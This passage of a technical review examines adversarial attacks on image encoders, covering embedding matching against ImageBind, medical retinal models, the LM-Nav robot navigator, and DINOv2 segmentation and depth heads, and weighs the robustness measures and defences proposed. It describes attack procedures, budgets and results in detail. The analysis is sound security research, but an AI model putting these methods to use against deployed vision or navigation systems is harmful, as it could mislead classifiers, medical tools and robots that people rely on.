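After 50 untargeted steps, the median universal quantile was 99.9% for all of these encoders, meaning that the typical altered picture was further from its original than 99.9% of unrelated pairs are from each other. The differences between encoders were very large after 5 steps, but after 50 the measure no longer distinguished them.

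Breakaway risk nevertheless stayed below half a percent. The altered picture was still closer to the original than to almost any other picture, so the attack seems to have pushed embeddings into empty space rather than towards other pictures. This supports the earlier suspicion that untargeted attacks move embeddings out of the region where natural pictures usually lie.

No encoder was best on every measure. AMDIM kept the largest distance from its targets and had the lowest overlap risk, but it also had the highest breakaway risk. SimCLR had the lowest breakaway risk, and PixPro was the most robust to short untargeted attacks. Petrov and Kwiatkowska concluded that developers should report several measures together.

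The last column is harder to reconcile with the others. The attack matched targets most closely on MOCOv2, with 20.5% of the distance remaining, but MOCOv2 had the lowest impersonation rate. AMDIM had the poorest match and the highest impersonation rate. A developer who chose the encoder with the lowest overlap risk would have picked the one easiest to fool after 50 steps. The comparison is inexact because the distances come from PASS and the impersonation rates from pets, and each encoder has its own set of correctly classified pets. AMDIM also did well against short attacks, with only 23.2% of impersonations succeeding after 3 steps. But among these seven encoders, a closer match did not mean a more successful attack. The remaining distance matters only relative to the head's margins, and label-free measures provide no information about those margins.

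### Adversarial training without labels

Petrov and Kwiatkowska then tried to make MOCOv2 more robust. MOCOv2 learns by contrast, pulling together the embeddings of two random crops of one picture and pushing them away from the embeddings of other pictures. They fine-tuned it in the same way for ten more epochs (passes through ImageNet), adding altered crops that the encoder had to place near unaltered crops of the same picture. This requires no labels.

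The three fine-tuned versions differ only in how the altered crops were made during training. One used targeted U-PGD, with another picture in the same batch as the target. A second used untargeted U-PGD. The third used changes that raised MOCOv2's own contrastive loss, rather than changes based on distance.

| Measure | MOCOv2 | Targeted | Untargeted | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative quantile, 10 steps | 52.1% | 87.4% | 88.9% | 91.6% |
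| Relative quantile, 50 steps | 20.5% | 62.8% | 64.8% | 71.7% |
| Universal quantile, 50 steps | 99.9% | 75.4% | 30.4% | 3.4% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median adversarial margin | −16.5% | 61.5% | 67.5% | 76.0% |
| Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |

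Fine-tuning improved every distance measure in all three versions. It cut overlap risk from 91.8% to zero, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 7 to 10 percentage points. By these figures alone, it had nearly solved the problem.

The impersonation test gave a very different result.

| Attack steps | MOCOv2 | Targeted | Untargeted | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
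| 10 | 62.8% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| 30 | 74.4% | 75.1% | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| 50 | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

The paper's abstract reports a twofold decrease in impersonation success, but that figure is for the shortest attack, which the text describes as 5 steps and the table as 3. With 50 steps, the decrease was between 0.2 and 4.6 percentage points. The 50-step result is the better guide to security because the attacker decides how long to run the attack, and running 50 steps instead of 3 takes little extra computation. On this evidence, label-free fine-tuning gave MOCOv2 almost no protection from an attacker who runs 50 steps.

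### Why the distances improved and the outcome barely did

Part of the gap comes from the strength of the attacks. Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured overlap risk with only 10 steps of 0.001, which can shift a pixel value by about 2.5 levels out of 255 from its random start. They give no step size for the impersonation rates, but their example impersonation images used steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.10. If the rates did too, 10 steps of that attack could change a pixel as much as 100 of the steps used to measure overlap risk.

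The defended encoders also did worse on the distance measures under longer attacks. In the version trained with targeted attacks, the median relative quantile fell from 87.4% after 10 steps to 62.8% after 50. If both attacks on a pair reach the median, the triangle inequality caps the adversarial margin at 75% after 10 steps and 26% after 50. The overlap risk of zero therefore applies to a weak attack. The paper doesn't give the overlap risk for 50 steps, which could well be higher.

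A further reason is that an input can be misclassified without any overlap. In the example on a line, the sturdier encoder kept the altered dog at 8, far from the cat at 0, and there was no overlap. But a classifier with its boundary between cats and dogs at 8.5 would label the altered dog a cat. Overlap risk compares the altered dog only with the altered cat and doesn't account for this boundary, which may lie very close to the original dog. After 50 steps, the typical attack on a defended encoder still covered roughly 30% to 40% of the distance to its target, which can easily be enough to cross the boundary.

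The choice of pictures may also have widened the gap. Two random photographs from PASS usually have little in common, whereas cats and dogs are both furry animals that people photograph in similar places. Their embeddings therefore probably start closer together, so the same movement covers a larger share of the distance between them.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe embedding robustness as a stronger requirement than classifier robustness, because it constrains an intermediate result as well as the final answer. This is true of an encoder whose embeddings hardly move under attack. An encoder whose embeddings move less than before, but still a good deal, may leave every label open to attack.

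The same fine-tuning on MOCOv3, a successor with a transformer architecture, reduced overlap risk from 62.8% to between 4.4% and 9.6% but made impersonation easier. Impersonation success rose from 21.0% to between 22.7% and 38.3% after 3 steps, and from 90.2% to about 95% in all three versions after 50 steps. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may have been too low and leave open whether transformers are inherently harder to protect this way.

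### The reply: visible distortions and short training

One of the paper's two defences of the MOCOv2 results is that a human auditor could detect the successful perturbations. These looked like noise on the standard encoders, but on the fine-tuned versions of MOCOv2 they were stronger and more meaningful, and some resembled features of the target animal. The example pictures support this, but Petrov and Kwiatkowska did not test whether people notice the changes. The defence also helps only services where somebody looks at the pictures.

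Later work gives the observation some support. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) attacked ordinary CLIP and four adversarially fine-tuned versions of it, moving each picture's embedding towards that of a text naming a chosen class. They then used an independent classifier to measure how much the score for the chosen class rose relative to the scores for random other classes. At a budget of 16/255, which lies between the two budgets of the 2022 study, this relative rise was 1.8 to 2.6 units larger for the fine-tuned encoders than for ordinary CLIP. Perturbations made on robust encoders thus contain more of what the target looks like. The effect was modest, however. Blending a picture half and half with a real photograph of the target produced a relative rise of roughly 5.4 units, and at 4/255 there was hardly any on any encoder. The scores also came from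 a classifier, so the result does not establish what a person would see.

Yang and Zhou also found that closeness to the target in the attacked encoder was a poor way to compare encoders. Of ordinary CLIP and the two fine-tuned versions in their first comparison, the attack came closest to the target on ordinary CLIP, yet the independent classifier found the least trace of the target there. This differs from impersonation because the independent classifier doesn't use the attacked encoder, but here too distance in one embedding space gave the wrong ranking.

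The other argument for adversarial training is that the fine-tuning was short, at ten epochs on an encoder that had already trained for 200. Petrov and Kwiatkowska expected that adversarial training throughout would reduce impersonation further, but they did not try it, and a later experiment gives some reason to doubt it. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned DINO, a transformer encoder trained without labels, for 100 epochs. Their method, DeACL, keeps the embeddings of unaltered pictures near those of the old encoder and pulls the embeddings of altered pictures towards them. Most of the gain came in about the first 10 epochs, after which robustness levelled off. This was also fine-tuning, so it does not show what training an encoder adversarially from the start would achieve.

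The experiment also produced a gap like the one in the impersonation test. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoder before and after fine-tuning and attacked them at a budget of 8/255. The embedding-level attack was untargeted, and the output-level attack was ordinary PGD on the probe.

| Probe accuracy | Unaltered pictures | Embedding-level attack | Output-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
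| CIFAR-10, original encoder | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned encoder | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| STL10, original encoder | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| STL10, fine-tuned encoder | 97% | 83% | 23% |

Here the output-level attacker, unlike the impersonation attacker, has the probe. The fine-tuned encoder stops the kind of embedding movement it was trained against, but an attacker who knows the probe's weights can still find a smaller movement in the direction that changes the probe's prediction. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the better result on STL10 to its pictures, which come from ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning. Even on STL10, accuracy under the output-level attack was only 23%.

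### Whether others adopted the measures

Few other studies appear to use the label-free measures. Kowalczuk and colleagues used essentially the same untargeted attack but scored it by its effect on labelled tasks, and they do not cite the 2022 paper. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) also reports success rates on labelled datasets. All but one of the earlier studies of encoder robustness that Pulfer and colleagues reviewed in 2025 examined encoders only as part of a classification task.

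In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) made a broad comparison of encoders trained without labels. They too measured robustness by the loss of performance on labelled tasks. Their results qualify a conclusion from 2022, when Petrov and Kwiatkowska found large differences in robustness between two transformers, MOCOv3 and the masked autoencoder MAE, and inferred that the training objective determines robustness and the architecture does not. Çağatan and colleagues compared architectures under the same objective and found that the effect of the architecture depends on the objective, since MOCOv3 was less robust as a transformer than as a ResNet, whereas DINO was more robust as a transformer.

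As Petrov and Kwiatkowska pointed out, good results on a labelled test for one task need not carry over to the next. Developers might still prefer labelled tests, because in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's own results the distance measures improved greatly while a real classifier remained almost as easy to fool. Their 2022 paper lists finding measures that better predict downstream robustness as an open problem.

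## Embedding matching in CLIP-type models and medical image models

In 2024 and 2025, a group at Florida State University applied embedding matching to large transformer encoders. Most of the tests used ImageBind, a public model that embeds images, text, sound and other inputs in one shared space and takes its image and text encoders from a version of CLIP. Salman and colleagues call the technique "classifier agnostic" and write that images with matched embeddings "will appear to be the same to any classifier". In the group's later tests on medical images, about a quarter of the altered images did not take the target's label, which gives a reason to doubt that claim.

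### The matching procedure

The attacker starts with a picture x₀ and looks for a change Δ that lowers

L(x₀ + Δ) = ½ ‖f(x₀ + Δ) − f(t)‖²

where t is the target picture. The gradient is, as before, the remaining gap between the embeddings multiplied by the transpose of the Jacobian J:

∇L = Jᵀ ( f(x₀ + Δ) − f(t) )

The product has one number for each pixel value, and that number is large when changing the pixel value would move the embedding along the gap. The attacker doesn't need to compute J itself, because one backward pass through the network gives the product directly.

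Salman and colleagues write this formula as an approximation, with J computed at the original picture. In practice, the software recomputes the gradient at each step, which also mattered in the 2016 experiment.

The original procedure has no perturbation budget. It takes plain gradient steps until the embeddings match, and Salman and colleagues checked afterwards that the pixel differences were small. A run took about 25,000 steps with a learning rate (the factor that multiplies the gradient) of 0.001, and about 3,000 steps at 0.09. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) added a budget ε, making the procedure a form of targeted PGD. Each run starts at the unaltered picture instead of a random point. Each step subtracts the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, instead of using only the gradient's sign, so pixel values with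 little influence hardly change. After the usual projection back into the budget, the run stops if the distance to the target embedding is below a threshold or it has reached the maximum number of steps.

### Sensitive and insensitive directions

ImageBind's image encoder maps 150,528 pixel values to 1,024 numbers, so its Jacobian has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. The Jacobian's rank is at most 1,024, so its null space contains at least 149,504 independent directions. Very small steps in these directions leave the embedding unchanged to first order.

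A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the space of pictures and ranks them by how sensitive the embedding is to each. A small step of length h along a direction with singular value s moves the embedding by s · h. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) uses the spread of these values to define an effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions an encoder is sensitive to around a given picture. Salman and colleagues found that in ImageBind a few directions had much larger singular values than the rest.

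They also measured sensitivity directly. For a direction d of length 1, they estimated the smallest number L_d for which

‖f(x₀ + βd) − f(x₀ + αd)‖ ≤ L_d · |β − α|

for all small α and β. Along the singular directions, the measured values agreed well with the singular values, so the linear approximation is good close to the picture. Along the directions that the attack followed, sensitivity was about two orders of magnitude higher than along random directions and four orders higher than in the null space.

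The null space does not support Salman and colleagues' conclusion that such models are inherently vulnerable, because every map from many numbers to fewer ignores some directions. An encoder that divides the 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 groups of 147 and outputs the average of each group has exactly 149,504 insensitive directions. Yet if each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, no average can change by more than 8/255, about 3% of its range, so an attacker could match two pictures only if their averages were already nearly equal. A large null space allows very different pictures to share an embedding, but the danger from small perturbations comes from the directions with large singular values.

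Part of the hundredfold gap between the attack and random directions comes from the number of dimensions. A random step spreads over all 150,528 directions, and most of it falls in the null space. If an encoder had 1,024 equal singular values, a step in a sensitive direction would still move the embedding √(150,528 / 1,024), or about 12, times as far as a typical random step of the same length. The averaging encoder has this gap and is safe. A factor of 100 suggests that ImageBind's sensitivity is concentrated in the equivalent of about 15 equally strong directions, if the attack followed the strongest one. Whether that sensitivity is large enough to be dangerous depends on how far the embedding has to move and how long a step the budget allows, which the ratio does not measure.

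### How far a small budget reaches

A budget of 8/255 per pixel value sounds tiny, but the changes add up over the whole picture. If every value moves by the full amount, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of

(8/255) · √150,528 ≈ 12.2

CLIP-type models commonly scale their embeddings to length 1, so two perpendicular embeddings are 1.41 apart. A perturbation can move one to the other if the average sensitivity is at least about 0.12 per unit of perturbation length. The required sensitivity is higher if the sensitive directions involve only part of the picture. For example, a perturbation confined to a tenth of the pixel values has a length of at most 3.8, so it needs an average sensitivity of about 0.37.

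Random noise can be much larger than the attack's perturbation without changing how a model classifies an image. In *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*, Salman, Shams and colleagues (2024) took one picture from each of ten classes and made 100 copies of each with added Gaussian noise. They report that ImageBind classified every copy correctly at standard deviations up to 0.3, although one of their illustrations shows an error at that level. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a length of about 116, nearly ten times that of the longest perturbation the budget of 8/255 allows. The attack succeeds with a much smaller change because nearly all of that change lies in directions to which the encoder responds.

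### Zero accuracy on Imagenette

The same study contains the group's largest test, which used Imagenette, a set of 13,394 photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, such as parachutes, churches and golf balls. ImageBind can classify these photographs without further training by embedding the ten class names as text and picking the name whose embedding has the largest dot product with the photograph's. Its accuracy on the unaltered photographs was 99.38%.

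Salman and colleagues then altered every photograph nine times, once for each wrong class. They used the real photograph whose embedding was closest to that class's average as the target. ImageBind's accuracy on the altered photographs was 0%. In a typical run, the cosine similarity to the target reached 0.98. The average change per pixel value stayed below 0.03, or about 8 levels out of 255, but individual values could change by more.

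The result is impressive for its scale, but the conditions favoured the attack. A photograph near the centre of its class probably lies far from the classifier's boundaries, so even an imperfect match gets the intended label. The ten classes are also easy to tell apart. The test used only one classifier head, a linear comparison with class names. It therefore shows that matching works against this head, while the claim that it works against any classifier depends on the exact-match argument.

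### Medical photographs

Shams and colleagues tested the projected version mainly on retinal photographs. Images in APTOS2019 are graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale, and those in RFMiD2020 are labelled normal or diseased. The researchers fine-tuned MIL-VT, a medical vision transformer, for these tasks. It has one embedding from the class token and another that combines the patch tokens, and they attacked each in turn. Each target was an image with a different true label. The ranges in the table cover budgets of 0.02 and 0.10, about 5 and 26 levels out of 255.

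| Dataset | Embedding matched | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share given the target's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019 | Class token | 81.3% | 5.5–6.0% | 75.4–76.4% |
| APTOS2019 | Patches | 81.3% | 5.0% | 73.9–74.4% |
| RFMiD2020 | Class token | 87.2% | 26.0–26.5% | 73.5–74.0% |
| RFMiD2020 | Patches | 87.2% | 27.0% | 73.0% |

On APTOS2019, about a fifth of the altered pictures received a grade that matched neither the original's nor the target's. RFMiD2020 has only two labels, so a picture that did not take the target's label kept its own. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 200 pictures per dataset, so differences of two or three points are not meaningful.

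Shams and colleagues also tested the attack on another model, MedViT, using small pictures of blood cells and skin lesions, but their figures are inconsistent. For skin lesions, they report 51.5% accuracy after the attack and a 73.5% success rate. These should total no more than 100%, because the model cannot give a picture both its own label and a different target's label. The blood-cell figures also total more than 100%. Either the columns describe different sets of pictures or one of them contains an error, so they only weakly support the conclusion that the attack works equally well on other models.

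All these changes were small by two standard measures of image similarity. Shams and colleagues wanted medical experts not to notice the changes, but they did not test this with any experts.

### Would any classifier see the same picture?

Shams and colleagues state that they matched the embeddings closely in all cases, and they attribute the remaining failures primarily to the classifier's errors. This explanation is partly right, because they scored the attack against the target's true label. If the embeddings had matched exactly, the classifier would have given each altered picture the same label as the target, and the attack would still have counted as a failure whenever the classifier mislabelled the unaltered target.

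If the embeddings matched exactly, the attack's success rate would equal the classifier's accuracy on the target pictures. Assuming that accuracy was the same as on the test pictures, the rate would be about 81% on APTOS2019 and 87% on RFMiD2020. The observed rates were 5 to 7 points lower on the first dataset and 13 to 14 points lower on the second. The first shortfall could be chance in samples of this size. The second is harder to explain that way, although the targets may have been harder than average to classify, since each had to come from the class opposite to its source. Shams and colleagues do not compare the classifier's answer on each altered picture with its answer on the target, which would have shown whether inexact matching caused the shortfall.

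The cosine similarities are more direct evidence that the matches were incomplete. The mean similarity to the target was 0.84 on APTOS2019 and 0.77 on RFMiD2020, compared with 0.34 and 0.37 to the original. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine similarity of c corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2c). The three similarities below therefore leave quite different gaps:

| Test | Cosine similarity to target | Distance at length 1 |
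|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, typical run | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| APTOS2019, mean | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| RFMiD2020, mean | 0.77 | 0.68 |

At a distance of 0.57 or 0.68, a classifier can easily separate the altered picture from the target if a decision boundary runs between them. Such boundaries may well lie close to the targets, because the grades of one eye disease differ less than parachutes and churches do. MIL-VT also produces two embeddings, and the attacker matched only one, so a head that uses both still receives an unmatched vector.

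Raising the limit on pixel changes made almost no difference, which suggests that the limit was not keeping the embeddings apart. The image quality reported on APTOS2019 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.0075 per pixel value, well below even the smaller limit of 0.02. The runs may have stopped too early, so a longer attack might produce closer matches and more of the intended labels.

The claim about any classifier is therefore true of identical embeddings but too strong for the pictures the group made. Even so, the classifier was right about only one in twenty of the altered pictures on APTOS2019. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) gives better evidence that approximate matches can mislead several kinds of head. It reports that altered pictures and sounds misled image generation, text generation, classification and audio retrieval, although the attacker did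 not know the downstream task.

The experiment by Shams and colleagues shows that an attacker can break the link between what a picture shows and where its embedding lies. They conclude more broadly that the representations are not semantically meaningful, but the experiment does not show that the link is missing for ordinary pictures, on which the same embeddings supported accuracies above 80%.

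### Text as the target

ImageBind embeds text and pictures in the same space, so the target can also be text, and an attacker needs no picture of the thing to be imitated. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) replaced f(t) in the loss with the text encoder's output for a chosen phrase. They matched photographs to 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens and counted a success when ImageBind assigned the altered picture to the chosen comment. The success rate was 100%.

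This test comes close to an output-level attack. ImageBind's classifier scores a picture by the dot product of its embedding with each candidate text's embedding, so the text embeddings are the classifier's weights. An attacker who matches one of them directly raises the score for the chosen answer. A perfect success rate here is therefore less surprising, and it is weak evidence about how the attack would perform against classifiers with other weights.

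Text was also harder to match than images. At a learning rate of 0.09, matching text took about 8,000 steps instead of 3,000. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.09 (about 23 levels out of 255) for one-token comments and 0.03 (about 8 levels) for three-token comments. Few values changed by close to the maximum, but the one-token attacks would have exceeded a strict limit of 8/255.

### Redirecting a navigation system

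*Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (Islam, Salman and colleagues, 2024) attacks LM-Nav, a system that guides a robot by written instructions, with both kinds of target. A language model extracts landmarks from the instructions, CLIP compares the landmarks with stored photographs of places, and a planner chooses a route through a map of those places.

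The attacker in this study can edit the stored photographs. For a chosen destination, the attack selects places along the shortest route and moves the embeddings of their photographs towards the landmark texts. If other places still match a landmark better, it moves the embeddings of those places' photographs towards an image that matches the landmark poorly. The matching stopped at a cosine similarity of 0.95 for image targets but only 0.75 for text targets.

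Islam and colleagues tested the attack on ten routes in each of two maps built from a robot's recordings. It changed the route and its endpoint in all 20 cases, but the robot reached the attacker's destination on only 90% of routes on the larger map and 30% on the smaller one. The researchers attribute the misses to the planner, which adds up similarity scores over all the landmarks and so sometimes returned to an earlier place with a high score. Successfully changing the embeddings therefore did not give the attacker full control over a head as complicated as this planner.

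### What the group proposed and tested as remedies

The first 2024 study suggests adding "alignment-sensitive components" to the encoder but does not test any. *Unaligning Everything* mentions adversarial training as a possible defence but leaves open whether it would work. Shams and colleagues, citing earlier work by others, note that adjusting the final linear layer does not solve the problem.

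The group did test a detector that adds random noise to a picture and flags it if its label changes. On Imagenette, altered pictures kept the target's label under noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, but most returned to their original class at 0.03, where unaltered pictures were still stable. The detector's accuracy was 50% at 0.02, 100% between 0.04 and 0.3, and 50% again at 0.9, where the noise also changed the labels of unaltered pictures. For the navigation system, Islam and colleagues reached 96.3% accuracy by measuring how far noise moved the embedding, though they chose the noise level on the same map. Shams and colleagues recommend the label test for medical pictures but give no figures.

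The attacker did not know about the detector in any of these tests. An adaptive attacker could look for a perturbation that survives the noise by averaging the matching loss over noisy copies of the image.

Another defence changes the encoder's internal activations. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, traced 500 matched images through the 12 layers of a vision transformer. The class token stayed close to the original's in the first three layers, drifted away in the middle six and moved sharply towards the target's in the last three. Their defence, NeuroShield-ViT, compares original and altered images to find neurons that matter only for the altered ones, then weakens those neurons' outputs. They report 77.8% accuracy on adversarial examples without retraining. But the defence relies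 on known attacks to identify those neurons, and an attacker who has the modified network can still compute gradients through it.

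## One perturbed image against classification, segmentation and depth estimation

Most of the experiments so far scored an attack by whether a picture received the wrong label, but many heads produce more than a label. A segmenter assigns every pixel to a class such as "road" or "dog", and a depth estimator predicts how far each pixel is from the camera. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents the successor to DINOv2, reports segmentation and depth results from linear heads on a frozen encoder. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups attacked the older DINO and DINOv2 encoders to see how many kinds of output they could spoil without using any head.

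### Class tokens and patch tokens

A vision transformer with 14-pixel patches turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patch tokens and one class token. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with a weighted mix of information from the others. After the last layer, the encoder outputs

f(x) = (c, p_1, …, p_256)

where c is the class token and p_i is the token for patch i. A simple classifier applies a linear function to c. A simple segmenter applies one to each p_i, which gives a coarse map of class scores, and then enlarges the map to the size of the picture. A depth head may join c to every p_i first.

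An attack that moves only c would therefore fool the classifier without affecting the segmenter, and an attack that moves only the patch tokens would do the reverse. In practice, moving one without the other is hard because attention mixes the tokens in every layer.

To test how much the choice of tokens matters, Pulfer and colleagues ran their untargeted attack on the class token, on the patch tokens and on both, for 50 PGD steps each. They limited the change in each pixel value to 8/255 and aimed for a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.6/255. The perturbations were thus much smaller overall than the per-pixel limit allows.

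### One picture, two tasks

The main comparison used a classifier and a segmenter trained on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, with two frozen DINOv2 encoders of 21 million and 85 million parameters. Segmentation was scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which takes the area where prediction and truth overlap, divides it by the area that either covers, and averages this ratio over classes. The baselines were two output-level attacks, one on the classifier and one on the segmenter. All scores are percentages, and a lower score means a more harmful attack.

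| Attack | Small encoder: classification | Small encoder: segmentation | Larger encoder: classification | Larger encoder: segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Both kinds of token | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Output-level, classification | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Output-level, segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

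All three embedding-level attacks severely damaged both tasks, so the choice of token affected the severity of the damage more than which task was damaged. The patch-token attack was the strongest everywhere, even on classification, which is surprising because it moved the class token less than the class-token attack did. On the small encoder, the cosine similarity between the original and altered class tokens was −0.3 after the patch-token attack and −0.8 after the class-token attack. The classifier may also have used the patch tokens, or the patch-token attack may have shifted the class token in a direction to which the classifier is more sensitive. As in the impersonation test on cats and dogs, the distance an embedding moved was a poor guide to the damage.

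The output-level attack on segmentation left about two fifths of the pictures correctly classified. The attack on classification reduced segmentation mIoU to between 14% and 20%, but the example pictures suggest this failure was milder than the score implies. The outlines of objects stayed almost the same, and often only their assigned class changed. mIoU counts a perfect outline with the wrong class as a complete miss, so a product that needs only the outlines might still work.

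The attack's effect also depends on which layer it targets. When it disturbed the class token of the sixth of twelve layers, 91.1% of pictures were still classified correctly, compared with 27.1% for the third layer and 7.5% for the last. Pulfer and colleagues do not explain why attacks on the middle layers are weaker.

### The price of breadth

To compare attacks across tasks, Pulfer and colleagues define relative efficiency as the damage an embedding-level attack does, divided by the damage from the output-level attack built for that task:

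η = 100 × (score under embedding-level attack − clean score) / (score under output-level attack − clean score)

For the class-token attack on segmentation with the small encoder, this ratio is (19.2 − 81.4) / (9.2 − 81.4), or 86%. The lowest ratio in the comparison is 80%, and the ratios for the patch-token attack range from 97% to 102%.

A value above 100% means that the attacker did more harm without the head than with it. An attacker who has the head can always ignore it, so the best output-level attack must do at least as much harm as any embedding-level one. The output-level attack on segmentation had evidently not found the worst perturbation, so using one image against several tasks weakens the attack somewhat more than these figures suggest.

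Pulfer and colleagues conclude that output-level attacks are stronger on the task they target, while embedding-level attacks affect more tasks. On DINOv2, the patch-token attack fell short of the specialised attacks by at most 2.4 points. The gap was larger for some of the other encoders in their set of 18. On MAE and I-JEPA, which learn by predicting hidden parts of pictures, the embedding-level attack did much less damage than the output-level ones. Smaller encoders were generally easier to attack, which Pulfer and colleagues attribute to these encoders' shorter embeddings.

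The same method also worked against image search, where the output is neither a label nor a mask. On photographs of Oxford buildings, it cut the mean average precision (a score for how high the correct pictures rank) from 82.1% to 0.6% with the smallest DINOv2 encoder and from 85.2% to 7.4% with the largest. It also lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 56% to 0.03%.

PaliGemma, which answers questions and writes captions, joins an image encoder called SigLIP to a language model. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only SigLIP, so they didn't have to run the much larger language model. PaliGemma's score for similarity to human captions fell from 131 to 16, and a picture of three dogs beside a fire hydrant got a caption about a cat eating a dead mouse. Accuracy on questions with open answers fell from 76.9% to 41.6%. It fell less on yes-or-no questions, from 95.9% to 76.0%, but guessing gets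 about half of those right.

### Depth estimation

Kowalczuk and colleagues had already tested depth estimation, which Pulfer and colleagues did not, in a 2024 benchmark that also covers classification and segmentation, using linear heads on DINO and DINOv2. Their embedding-level attack, EmbedAttack, starts from random noise and takes 20 PGD steps of 2/255, within a limit of 8/255, to maximise the Euclidean distance from the original embedding. It disturbs the class token for classification and the patch tokens for segmentation or depth estimation. The attacker therefore needs to know roughly what kind of task the head performs, but doesn't need the head itself. Because the attack differs between tasks, the benchmark doesn't show that one image fools all three heads.

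The output-level attacks used the same budget and number of steps. They were ordinary PGD for classification, SegPGD for segmentation and DepthPGD for depth estimation. SegPGD first concentrates on the pixels that the segmenter still classifies correctly, then gradually gives more weight to the others. DepthPGD raises the loss used to train the depth head.

The table shows the results for the two DINOv2 encoders and the results of a later attack on attention. Segmentation scores are for ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes, and depth errors are in metres for NYU-Depth v2, a dataset of indoor images.

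| Attack at 8/255 | Segmentation, small | Segmentation, larger | Depth error, small | Depth error, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 45% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| EmbedAttack on patch tokens | 1% | 0% | 1.54 | 1.29 |
| SegPGD or DepthPGD | 1% | 1% | 2.60 | 2.74 |
| Attention | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Embedding, from the attention study | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| Attention and embedding combined | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.46 | 1.34 |

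On segmentation, EmbedAttack was as harmful as the attack built for the task. On depth, it roughly tripled the error, while DepthPGD raised it more than fivefold. Part of this difference comes from how the tasks are scored. A segmentation score can't fall below zero, so two attacks of different strength may both reach zero, but a depth error can keep growing. An attacker who has the depth head can keep pushing its predictions away from the truth. EmbedAttack only moves the patch tokens away from their original values, and much of that movement may have little effect on the predicted depth.

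DepthPGD was probably well short of the worst case. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) raised the depth error of the small DINOv2 encoder from 0.55 to 6.41 with a 50-step output-level attack at only 3/255. They maximised the root-mean-square error directly, whereas Kowalczuk and colleagues used a training loss that compares logarithms of depth and gives less weight to errors shared by the whole picture. The depth heads may also have differed, but an error more than twice DepthPGD's at less than half the budget suggests that the 2024 figures understate the danger.

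### Disturbing attention instead of the embedding

The last three rows of the table come from *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, in which Silva, Becattini and Seidenari attack the weights that a transformer uses to mix its tokens. Each attention head (a part of a transformer layer, unrelated to the heads built on an encoder) computes a table A, whose entry A_rc is the weight that token r gives to token c. The attack minimises

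the sum over attention heads of the average of A_rc · A'_rc

where A belongs to the original picture and A' to the altered one. The average covers only patch tokens, and the attack uses only the last layer. If a patch originally gave weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two others, its products add up to 0.68, and they fall to 0.32 if the two weights swap. Minimising the products thus shifts weight from the patches that mattered most to ones that mattered little. Like an embedding-level attack, this requires the encoder but neither labels nor a head.

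Silva and colleagues compared disturbing attention with moving the embedding, and with a combination of the two. On classification at 2/255, moving the embedding of one transformer succeeded on 97.9% of pictures, and disturbing attention succeeded on 86.4%. Disturbing attention did more damage on captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. They infer that tasks that depend on spatial relations are more vulnerable to attacks on attention, while tasks that depend on a picture's overall content are more vulnerable to attacks on the embedding.

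The comparison with EmbedAttack weakens that inference. On depth, the attention attack produced errors of 1.50 and 1.35 metres, and EmbedAttack produced 1.54 and 1.29 with 20 steps instead of 250. Both reduced segmentation performance to almost nothing. EmbedAttack, which targets the patch tokens in the embedding, therefore did about as well as the attention attack, so attention's apparent advantage may come from comparing it with a weaker embedding objective. The combined objective is still useful to an attacker who doesn't know the task, since it came close to the better of its two component objectives in nearly every test.

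### An encoder hardened for classification

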